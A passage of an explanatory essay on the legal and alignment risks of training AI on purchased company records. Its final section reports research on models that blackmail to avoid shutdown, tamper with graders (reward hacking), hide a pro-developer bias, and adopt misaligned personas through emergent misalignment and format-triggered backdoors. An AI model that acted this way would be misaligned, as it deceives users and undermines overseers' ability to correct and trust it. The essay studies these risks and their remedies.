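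An airline may share this material only with people who need it for transport security work, unless the TSA authorizes other disclosures in writing. A developer training a general model would not normally qualify. Once the airline no longer needs the material, it must destroy it thoroughly enough to "preclude recognition or reconstruction". If the TSA applied that standard to model weights, a model that could reproduce a screening procedure would fail it.

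Airlines must mark such documents, but a program that searches for the markings would miss many restricted messages. In 2003 the TSA sent air marshals an ordinary, unmarked text message cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas, and a marshal named Robert MacLean told a reporter. Three years later the TSA decided that the message contained sensitive security information. MacLean eventually won his job case in the Supreme Court under whistleblower law. An archive of 500 million chat messages probably contains other unmarked messages that could later be found to be restricted.

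### Honest reporting and training data

Airlines also hold reports that crews wrote about their own mistakes. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to a committee that includes a representative of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the committee accepts the report and the pilot completes any retraining it recommends, the FAA takes milder action than it otherwise might. The program exists to collect reports of mistakes that nobody else may have noticed.

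The FAA has long held that voluntary reporting depends on confidentiality. When it issued *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), airlines were refusing to let the agency take flight recorder data off their premises because they feared disclosure laws would force it to release the data. Some commenters suggested making the reports compulsory. The FAA answered that companies under such a duty tend to report "exactly what is required and nothing more." Others asked it to publish summaries without names. It declined to promise this in every case because it expected that fewer people would take part if it did.

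The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* bars the FAA, and anyone who receives the information from the FAA, from disclosing it. Congress added "third party" to that list in 2024 and told the FAA to update its regulations within 180 days, but the statute still doesn't mention the airline's own copy, which leaves a large gap in the protection. Courts have treated the airline's copy inconsistently. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the judge ordered the airline to give the victims' lawyers sensitive safety data, according to AviationPros' *More Protection?*, but shielded employees' voluntary reports. After a Comair crash in Kentucky in 2006, another federal court ordered the airline to hand over such reports.

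An airline that sold its safety reports to an AI developer would therefore probably not break this statute. It might break its agreement with its staff and the FAA, but any party can end that agreement at any time, and an airline that has stopped flying no longer needs its crews' cooperation.

Removing the pilot's name from a safety report would do little to hide who wrote it. According to the FAA's *Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information as Protected* (2003), a flight crew's report of an altitude error includes the date, time, place, altitude and flight number. Airlines' databases of these reports leave out only the employee's name. The flight number and date normally narrow the author to two pilots. Spirit's archive also lists 5,014,676 crew pairings, according to The Next Web, so someone with both sets of records could look up who those two pilots were.

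It is unknown whether crews would report less if their reports became training data. The FAA's evidence concerns public release, which is different from use in training. Even public release may not deter reporting, since NASA publishes many of the reports sent to its separate reporting system and still receives a great many. But NASA removes everything that could reveal the author, and it neither employs nor disciplines pilots, so its experience may not apply to a developer with a $10 million archive and a contractor paid to keep records linked.

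Selling Spirit's safety reports might lead crews at other airlines in financial trouble to report less, because they might expect their reports to be sold too. Spirit's own crews no longer fly for Spirit, so they can't respond this way. The effect would be hard to measure because there is no record of the reports that crews choose not to file. Spirit's November terms excluded safety records from the sale, which seems right because Google lost little and other airlines depend heavily on the reports. An airline could still train a model on such reports for its own safety staff, who are already allowed to read them.

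### Energy infrastructure

In 2003, the year it published the Enron emails, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission adopted rules to keep some energy records secret. The rules cover critical energy infrastructure information, which means specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about critical infrastructure that could help someone plan an attack. The general location of a pipeline doesn't qualify, but a study of which substations would black out a city if they failed together might. Outsiders who need the information can ask the Commission for it, explain why, and sign a confidentiality agreement.

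These rules cover information that companies submit to the government or that agencies produce. For a power company's own files, the more important limits are mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. They require the company to protect information that someone could use to break into the computers controlling the grid. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

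The standards exempt harmless fragments, such as one device's name or a network address without context. This makes sense for separate documents but works less well for a mailbox. Suppose one email names the computer that controls a substation, another gives its network address, and in a third someone complains that a supplier's old remote login still works. A screening program might treat each email as harmless, but an attacker who had all three would know where to try to get in. A model trained on them could combine these details in one answer.

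Under the standards, a person has access to protected information if they can both obtain and use it. A power company that trained a customer-service model on its control room's mail could therefore be giving access to every customer able to get the model to reveal the details. It would be safer to keep such mail out of any model that people outside the control room can use.

### Exports through a chatbot

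Export controls restrict technical information that could help a foreign military, even when it belongs to an ordinary manufacturer. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civil and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons. How strict the rules are depends on the subject. Commerce places only light controls on most airliner maintenance instructions, but a company needs a licence to send some know-how for making jet engine turbine blades to any country except Canada.

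Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. This can cause trouble before training begins. If a developer buys an engine maker's emails and an Indian engineer on a work visa reads the blade specifications while checking the files, the developer may have exported them to India. The same applies to staff at a contractor hired to remove names from the files.

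The engine maker might fine-tune a model on those specifications and let customers abroad use it. The regulations don't mention memorized text, but in 2016 the State Department considered a similar question about technical files on shared computer systems. It concluded that theoretical or potential access to technical data is not a release. A release does occur if a foreign person actually gets the data, and whoever provided the access is the exporter.

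By analogy, an export would occur when an answer revealed the specifications to a foreign user, not merely when the model was opened to foreign users. Each such answer to a user in a country for which an export licence is required could be a separate violation. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The regulations control information regardless of its wording, so a model can disclose restricted information without copying a document exactly. The extraction tests described earlier would miss a model that paraphrased a method for cooling a turbine blade. Commerce does not control published information, however, so a model that learned the same method from textbooks would reveal nothing restricted. To tell these cases apart, an engineer could compare the model's answer with the open literature and with the answer of a version trained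 without the company's files. This is much slower than matching strings of text because it requires an expert in turbine blades.

Sending the weights to a server abroad is closer to sending the files themselves, at least if the recipient can extract the specifications. The Commerce Department doesn't count a transfer of unclassified technology as an export if it is strongly encrypted end to end and nobody stores it in Russia, China or certain other countries. This exclusion helps with storing the model abroad, but the server has to decrypt the model to run it.

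Whether the government should control powerful models regardless of their training data is a separate question. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. That decision did not remove the controls on the engine maker's specifications.

### Secrets that belong to someone else

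US law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The measures usually include confidentiality agreements and limits on who can open a file. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue over improper acquisition, disclosure or use.

A company can lose legal protection for its trade secrets by selling them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. A buyer's promise of confidentiality, such as the one Google gave for Spirit's files, can preserve the right, at least until a public model outputs the secret.

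Selling company email can also break confidentiality agreements that protect customers' and suppliers' secrets. Suppose a parts supplier gives an airline a discount, and the airline agrees to use the figure only to run the contract and to show it to nobody else. If the airline then sells an AI developer emails that include the figure, it breaks that agreement. The developer never signed the agreement, but can still be liable for using the secret if it knew, or had reason to know, that the airline had a duty to limit its use. A developer that buys 100 million business emails should expect some of them to contain information covered by confidentiality agreements.

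The supplier may not find out in time to object. The Next Web lists due diligence reports, lender materials and opinions on the fairness of mergers among Spirit's files. In 2022 Spirit agreed to merge first with Frontier and then with JetBlue, and companies in merger talks usually exchange confidential figures. An outsider could not tell from the words "due diligence reports" whose figures the reports contained.

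The buyer's protection in a bankruptcy sale might block some suppliers' claims to the files. It should not settle whether a later use of a supplier's secret is lawful, because Spirit could not sell permission it never had. Courts have not yet decided this question for model training. A supplier can also sue the bankrupt seller for breaking the agreement, but the seller may have little money left.

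A supplier's claim to confidentiality can also be weak. Many confidentiality agreements expire after a few years, and some courts have refused to protect information after that. A confidentiality footer on an email usually doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it. And if a model's outputs disclose the discount to enough people, it is no longer secret, regardless of who was at fault.

A rival who extracts the secret may also be liable. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sending a model thousands of queries to recover a supplier's prices seems fairly similar, unlike receiving the discount in answer to an ordinary customer question.

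Competition law can also limit training on company records, regardless of what anyone has promised. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it used rival landlords' private lease data to align their prices. Under settlement terms proposed in November 2025, any private lease data RealPage used to train its models would have to be at least twelve months old. The proposed settlement is one of the few US legal documents that set a condition on training itself. A waiting period suits prices because they go out of date, but it would give less protection to a manufacturing process that has stayed secret for twenty years.

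### Work messages in the United States

The people who wrote the emails usually have weaker rights than the suppliers mentioned in them. An employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs. Federal wiretapping and stored-communications law generally lets a company read what is on a mail system it runs. Most companies tell new staff to expect no privacy on that system. According to AESOP Academy (2026), Ifeoma Ajunwa of Yale told Reuters that federal law places essentially no limit on workplace surveillance.

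Employers can largely use ordinary workplace messages as they choose, but there are exceptions. Transport employers need a worker's specific written consent to release that worker's individual drug test results to third parties. Disability law requires employers to keep the results of medical examinations confidential, though it generally doesn't cover an illness that someone mentions to a colleague in chat. Labour law restricts spying on employees who are organizing a union. A few states, including New York, require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, but this notice doesn't give staff a right to refuse the monitoring.

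Since 2023, California's Consumer Privacy Act has let workers at covered companies ask what personal information their employer holds about them, request its deletion, and opt out of its sale. An employer's bankruptcy does not automatically remove the right to opt out. The act exempts transfers in which the buyer takes control of all or part of the business, but a developer that buys only the archive does not take control of the business.

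These rights have limits that weaken them in this market. The act doesn't cover de-identified data, so an employee can't opt out of a sale if the scrubbing meets California's standard. It also mostly covers businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million or handle large amounts of personal data, so many of the failed startups now selling their Slack archives would be too small. An employer can also refuse to delete records it must keep by law.

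California has gone further than most places in recognizing that a model can contain personal data. Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has included AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" among the forms personal information can take. A worker whose phone number a model can recite therefore has a good argument that her rights cover the model as well as the mailbox. It is less clear what a company must do to comply, because unlearning is unreliable.

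### Meta's recording of its own staff

A company that is still operating can collect training data as its employees work. In April 2026 Meta told US-based staff that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots, in a project called the Model Capability Initiative. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report, gives Meta's explanation that its models struggled with simple things such as choosing from dropdown menus. A spokesperson said Meta would not use the data to assess performance and that safeguards protected sensitive content, but did not specify what the software would leave out.

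Keystroke records capture much more than how people use menus. Meta staff worried about recordings of passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and at first they could not opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition to end the project. Some feared that they were training their replacements. This was plausible, because Meta's chief technology officer had just described a future in which agents "primarily do the work", and the company was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce from 20 May.

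Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026) reports that on 2 June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. A pause helps when an employee expects a sensitive task, but less when a colleague unexpectedly writes about a divorce.

Three weeks later Meta suspended the project because everyone at the company had been able to open data from it. The exposed employee data spanned 45,000 database tables, according to a security notice cited in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The data included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed it. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) attributes the exposure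 to badly set permissions, not an outside attacker.

Collecting training data created a second store of sensitive records, and Meta failed to restrict who could open it, so the records were exposed without any model having to memorize them. The promise about performance assessments also became harder to rely on, because a manager could have looked at the records. In September the project was still suspended, and Meta said participation would be optional if it resumed. The company has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings.

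### European data protection and works councils

Meta limited the project to staff in the United States, where the law made it much easier. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis to train on employees' messages, just as it does for customers' data. Consent seldom works, because employees who depend on the company for a salary can't freely refuse. The company can instead argue that its legitimate interests outweigh those of its staff, who then have a right to object. A legitimate interest is not enough for details about health or union membership, and a large mailbox will almost certainly contain both.

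European human rights law also protects some private life at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages to his fiancée and brother on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the engineer, even though the company had banned private use of the account. The Court accepted that employers may monitor staff but required national courts to check whether the employer had given notice, had a good reason, and could have used a less intrusive method.

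In Germany, employees who have a works council, an elected body that represents them, can stop a project before it starts. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance, and if the two can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This rule clearly covers software that records keystrokes. It is less certain whether the rule covers fine-tuning a model on old emails, but it probably covers a model that can answer questions about a named employee's work.

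A works council's agreement does not make every use of employee data lawful. One German company tested new personnel software with real staff data. Its works council had agreed to the use of a few details, such as names and start dates, but the company also uploaded salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must comply with the whole data protection regulation, and in May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who had sued. The case concerned testing software rather than training a model, but loading real personnel files into a training environment is very similar. A single €200 award will not deter a large company, but claims from thousands of employees could.

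### Whether to allow the training

Letting companies train on staff records, or sell them for training, could produce useful tools. Meta's spokesperson argued that agents meant to help people with everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people do them. That is plausible, and employees could benefit from a tool that took over tedious work. But the benefit of using real records is still unproven, and at Meta the same employees faced the layoffs.

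The money from a sale is a more concrete benefit. A bankrupt company owes its creditors the best price it can get, and those creditors can include unpaid staff. But the amounts are modest. If all of Google's $10 million went to the 17,000 people who lost their jobs at Spirit, each would get about $590, and lenders and lawyers often have to be paid first.

Supporters can also point out that nobody has publicly identified a person harmed by a model trained on purchased company records. This is a fair argument against banning the trade outright, but weak evidence that it is safe, because large purchases began only recently and leaks from a model are easy to miss.

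Opponents reply that they have objections besides the harm from a leak. Willing quotes an identity specialist who noted that people had given consent to Spirit, not to Google. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji add that approving such sales would encourage employers to collect as much data about their staff as possible, in case they could later sell it. Meta's project makes this easier to believe, since it recorded activity that the company would otherwise have had little reason to keep.

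Spirit's employees won better terms mostly because they had unions, several of which had objected to the sale, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. Most American workers don't belong to a union, and a startup that sells its chats while closing down without a bankruptcy case may never go before a judge. The law could require every seller to notify its staff, leave out medical, disciplinary and safety files, and let employees enforce the buyer's promises. Google accepted the exclusions and still went ahead with the purchase, so such a rule would probably not end these sales.

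## How training on documents can change what a model aims at

Privacy and secrecy rules restrict what a model may reveal, so a model could satisfy all of them, never repeating a name or a discount, and still pick up the aims of the people whose messages it was trained on. An inherited objective is an aim that a model acquires from its training data without its developer having chosen it. "Aim" here means a steady tendency to steer answers towards some result, such as fewer refunds, across many different tasks, and need not imply that the model wants anything.

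### From predicting a writer to acting like one

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and a passenger asks for her money back. The refund desk's reply begins "We would be glad to offer you a", and the next word is "voucher". A model that has learned only how airlines write might give that word a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. A model that has also learned from earlier emails that this desk avoids paying cash might give it 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. Training reduces loss, so over thousands of replies it favours weights that track what the writer is trying to achieve, even though nobody has labelled the emails with the desk's policy.

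Pretraining text comes from millions of writers with conflicting aims. To predict all of it, a model must be able to continue text in many characters, using clues in the text to settle on one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the helpful assistant users talk to is one of these characters, or personas, which later training draws out and refines.

Fine-tuning on one kind of writer can change which character is the default. In a simplified version, let *H* be a helpful adviser and *S* an agent who puts the company first, and let each training example pair a request $x_i$ with a reply $y_i$. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the replies come from *S*:

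$$\frac{P(S\mid \text{data})}{P(H\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(S)}{P(H)}\prod_i \frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,S)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,H)}.$$

If *S* starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and each reply is twice as likely to come from *S* as from *H*, ten replies bring the odds to about even. Training adjusts weights gradually and doesn't do this calculation, but the formula is still a useful guide. It suggests that a slight bias, repeated consistently, can matter more than one shocking email, and that the request matters as much as the reply. If the passenger had asked for a voucher, both characters would have offered one, and the example would barely change the odds.

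An agent who puts the company first when handling refunds would probably do the same with complaints and contract terms. A model that has shifted towards that character may therefore behave like it in tasks that the training data never covered.

### Knowing an aim and pursuing it

A model trained on the airline's mail may be able to report that the refund desk preferred vouchers. This is ordinary knowledge, and often the reason for buying the records. If someone tells the model to answer as the refund desk, it may push vouchers, which is imitation on request. It has inherited the objective only if it pushes vouchers without being asked to, for instance when a user of an unrelated advice service asks how to get her money back.

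A model can know a character's views without fully adopting them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should act and why. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a finished commercial model, showed this gap. But the experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better.

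Models sometimes favour a company without being asked to. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes a test in which Claude estimated the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst. It gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it did not disclose the bias. The test is evidence that such biases occur, but it doesn't show whether training on company documents causes them.

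### Insecure code and bad advice

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known evidence that narrow training can change a model's general conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for this kind of broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

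Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this dataset also passed the standard test. This fits the account based on characters, since a helpful adviser would write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it.

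In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so someone skimming the training data could miss the problem.

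In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues made the effect stronger and easier to produce by using datasets of risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team got 40% misaligned answers from a model with 14 billion parameters, with 99% of its answers coherent. Turner's team also found some misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and after training only the smallest possible LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. The financial examples need not look criminal. A similar set of 6,000 in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes advice to put emergency savings into volatile assets or borrow to speculate.

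Wang and colleagues found evidence of the shift in character by examining GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions made malicious answers rarer. Several others responded to sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

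These interventions are good evidence that GPT-4o already had something like a villain character in it and that fine-tuning made that character more active. They are weaker evidence about subtler aims, because a comically evil character is much easier to recognize than an employee who is a little too loyal. Anthropic's *persona selection model* post leaves open whether later training gives models goals that don't belong to any character, and whether the theory will hold as developers do more of that training.

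### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Flattery is much more common in company mail than malice. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how excessive flattery and unsafe advice spread from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, varying the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. They measured how often each model showed the trait on the subject it was trained on and on other subjects.

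The two rates followed a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope β measures how closely the rate on the new subject follows the rate on the old one. If β were 0.5 and α were 0, a model that gave unsafe answers to 98% of medical questions would give them to 84% of questions about home repairs.

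For flattery, the points lay close to the line where both rates are equal. A model that learned to flatter people in 60% of its legal answers would flatter them in roughly 60% of its financial answers. Unsafe advice usually spread less completely. For a model that the researchers had left out of the calculation, the line predicted the spread of flattery well and the spread of unsafe advice only moderately well.

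Most ordinary training choices didn't change the slope much. A lower learning rate or a shorter run reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the trait. LoRA didn't contain the spread either. For the one model where Mukherjee and colleagues made the full comparison, the slopes for unsafe advice differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a small, detachable LoRA file has only a narrow effect while in use.

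Training only the last three layers of a model reduced the spread of unsafe advice. In that model, slopes were lower than after full fine-tuning for all ten pairs of subjects, with a median difference of 0.28. But the restriction had little effect on flattery, which a sales or support archive is more likely to contain than unsafe advice.

### Harmless facts that point to one person

In the experiments with bad code and advice, every flawed answer was harmful by itself. Betley and colleagues showed in December 2025 that harmless answers can also shift a model's whole persona. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the dataset had 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. None of these answers would alarm a reviewer. Betley's team mixed the 90 examples with 3,000 ordinary ones, so the Hitler examples made up less than 3% of the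 data, and trained GPT-4.1 on the mixture seven times.

All 90 questions also included a request to answer in an unusual format. The model identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally unless it was asked to use that format. When it was asked, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in a replication by Dubiński and colleagues, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

This resembles a company archive more than the insecure code does. A reviewer could read a thousand of the refund desk's emails, find each one polite and lawful, and still miss that together they describe someone who avoids paying customers. But GPT-4.1 had already been trained on a great deal of text about Hitler, so the 90 clues only had to identify him. No model has been trained on much text about the refund desk of a small defunct airline. Training on its mail is more likely to bring out a familiar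 type, such as a stubborn claims handler, than to create a new character.

### Documents that only describe a behaviour

Archives also contain strategy papers, manuals and meeting notes, which discuss conduct without demonstrating it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment with documents of this kind. The researchers wrote two collections of invented documents about Claude. Claude always engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by breaking the intent of a task, in one collection and never does in the other. Neither includes an example of it. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other and then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat.

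| Model | Before | After "Claude always cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, an Anthropic model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model in a separate series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |

The table gives the share of answers that met the researchers' criteria for reward hacking. Some of those criteria were loose, such as using pretentious language, so an honest model could also meet them. Tampering with the program that graded a coding task was a clearer case. After a little training that taught only answer formatting, the Haiku model trained on the first collection attempted this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model that had read neither collection. One model did not cheat more after training on the first collection, and another did not cheat less after training on the second.

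The documents described Claude itself, so it is uncertain whether the findings apply to company records. A memo that tells airline staff to offer vouchers first is about the staff, and a model could learn the policy without applying it to its own answers. The first collection was also large, at about 150 million tokens, and the models went through it three times. SimpleClosure's advertised total averages about 30 million tokens per company, covering everything from payroll to office birthdays.

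Hu and colleagues then trained the Haiku models further using more realistic methods, either on good example conversations or with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers. This removed the increase in tampering and nearly all of the increase in deception. Slight increases in reward hacking remained, though some could be due to chance.

A further experiment gives some reason for caution about this success. The researchers took models that now showed few signs of aiming for a high score and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but the ones that had read the "always cheats" documents reasoned about maximizing their reward far more often than the others. The documents had apparently made those models more likely to learn this reasoning later, even though ordinary testing would have found little wrong. The same could happen if a developer trained a model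 on company documents and then in a simulated workplace with a badly designed score.

### When good aims spread

If documents can pass on bad aims, they should also be able to pass on good ones, and Anthropic now uses them to do so. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to reduce models' misconduct in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns it will soon be shut down and finds evidence of an affair that it could use to blackmail the person responsible for the shutdown. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose misconduct in an average of 22% of runs.

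The researchers first trained the model directly on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the example answers also included reasoning about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it reached about 1%.

A different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement. It took 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the direct approach. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The advice data also improved results on a separate, automated audit of general conduct. Training directly on the dilemmas did not improve held-out audits, so it mainly made the original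 test less useful for finding problems.

In a different set-up, training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach harmlessness, but Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that it would last through training on tasks that reward cheating.

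Other work at Anthropic gives a less hopeful picture of alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that this training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the ethical advice is compatible with this, because several of Kutasov and colleagues' other methods failed to generalize. They found the successful ones by trying many versions of the data and testing each on cases unlike the training examples.

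Unwanted aims picked up from company mail may usually stay narrow too, showing up only in similar work. That would protect people who use the model for something else, but not the customers of a company that deploys it in the same kind of work as the mail. Poor generalization also weakens the remedy, because safety training in ordinary chat may not change how the model behaves when it works through a queue of tickets.

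Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in Claude 4, whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. They concluded that when the model acted through software tools in fictional dilemmas, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. On one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Companies often give their support agents other names, which could weaken the link to the character the developer trained.

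Reasoning may also make a difference in company archives. Tickets mostly record what staff did, while manuals and managers' comments explain why. If models pick up unwanted aims the way they picked up the constitution's, a few hundred pages explaining why staff should hold back refunds could influence a model more than thousands of recorded refusals. None of these experiments tested this with an ordinary commercial aim. The advice dataset does show that a small amount of text can change a model, since its 3 million tokens are a tenth of an average SimpleClosure archive.

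### Mixing in good data

Almost any real training set would contain far more good examples than bad ones. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, in training sets of 6,000. Wrong health advice caused mild misalignment once it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code had to reach 75%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), six models trained on equal amounts of harmful advice and ordinary chat mostly stayed well behaved. The exception was Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 percentage points).

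Harmless answers to the usual questions may be misleading, however. Dubiński and colleagues also tested models with questions that resembled the bad part of their training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison if the dish included fish and were harmless otherwise. In another, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The questions for the code models resembled the insecure code only in asking for the answer in a short Python template.

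| Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder of the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

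Adding good data taught the models when to misbehave but did not remove the misbehaviour. Even a slight reminder could trigger it. The fish model gave normal answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. For GPT-4o, cutting insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data hardly changed the rate of misalignment when the template was present, and some misalignment remained in models trained on only 5% insecure code.

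### Training on good data afterwards

Later training works better, at least against this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on just 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good data can therefore suppress the broad misconduct while leaving more of the insecure coding in place.

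Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with up to 10,000 helpful conversations and again added the Python template. After training on all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the template. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave none in that test. This result is much less worrying than those for mixed data. It could still matter in a system that handles millions of requests in the triggering format, although most requests are less provocative than the test questions.

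A developer can also use inoculation prompting, which means adding an explanation for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. For company mail, the developer might tell the model before each reply that the writer is following the airline's refund policy. The helpful adviser could then have written the same reply, so training would be less likely to change the model's default character.

Results with this method are mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten GPT-4.1 models on the Hitler answers with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of cases. With the instruction, they did so almost every time, and some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different explanation worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back. The control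 from the original code experiment also has this weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class, while models trained on secure code gave almost none.

### From experiments to company archives

How much of this applies to company records depends first on how a developer uses them. Suppose a developer adds one archive of 30 million tokens to a pretraining collection of 15 trillion, and 1% of the archive shows staff acting against customers' interests. Those passages would make up two out of every 100 million tokens, less than a millionth of the smallest share of bad data in the mixing experiments. At that share, the model is very unlikely to pick up aims peculiar to one company. Aims that most companies share would add up across archives, but they are already common in public text.

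Fine-tuning can bring the share back up. An airline that wants a model for its refund desk will train it on the desk's replies, and nearly all of them may lean the same way. The airline's full archive would still include schedules, lunch plans and messages about engine parts, but the model would train on the records with the most consistent aim.

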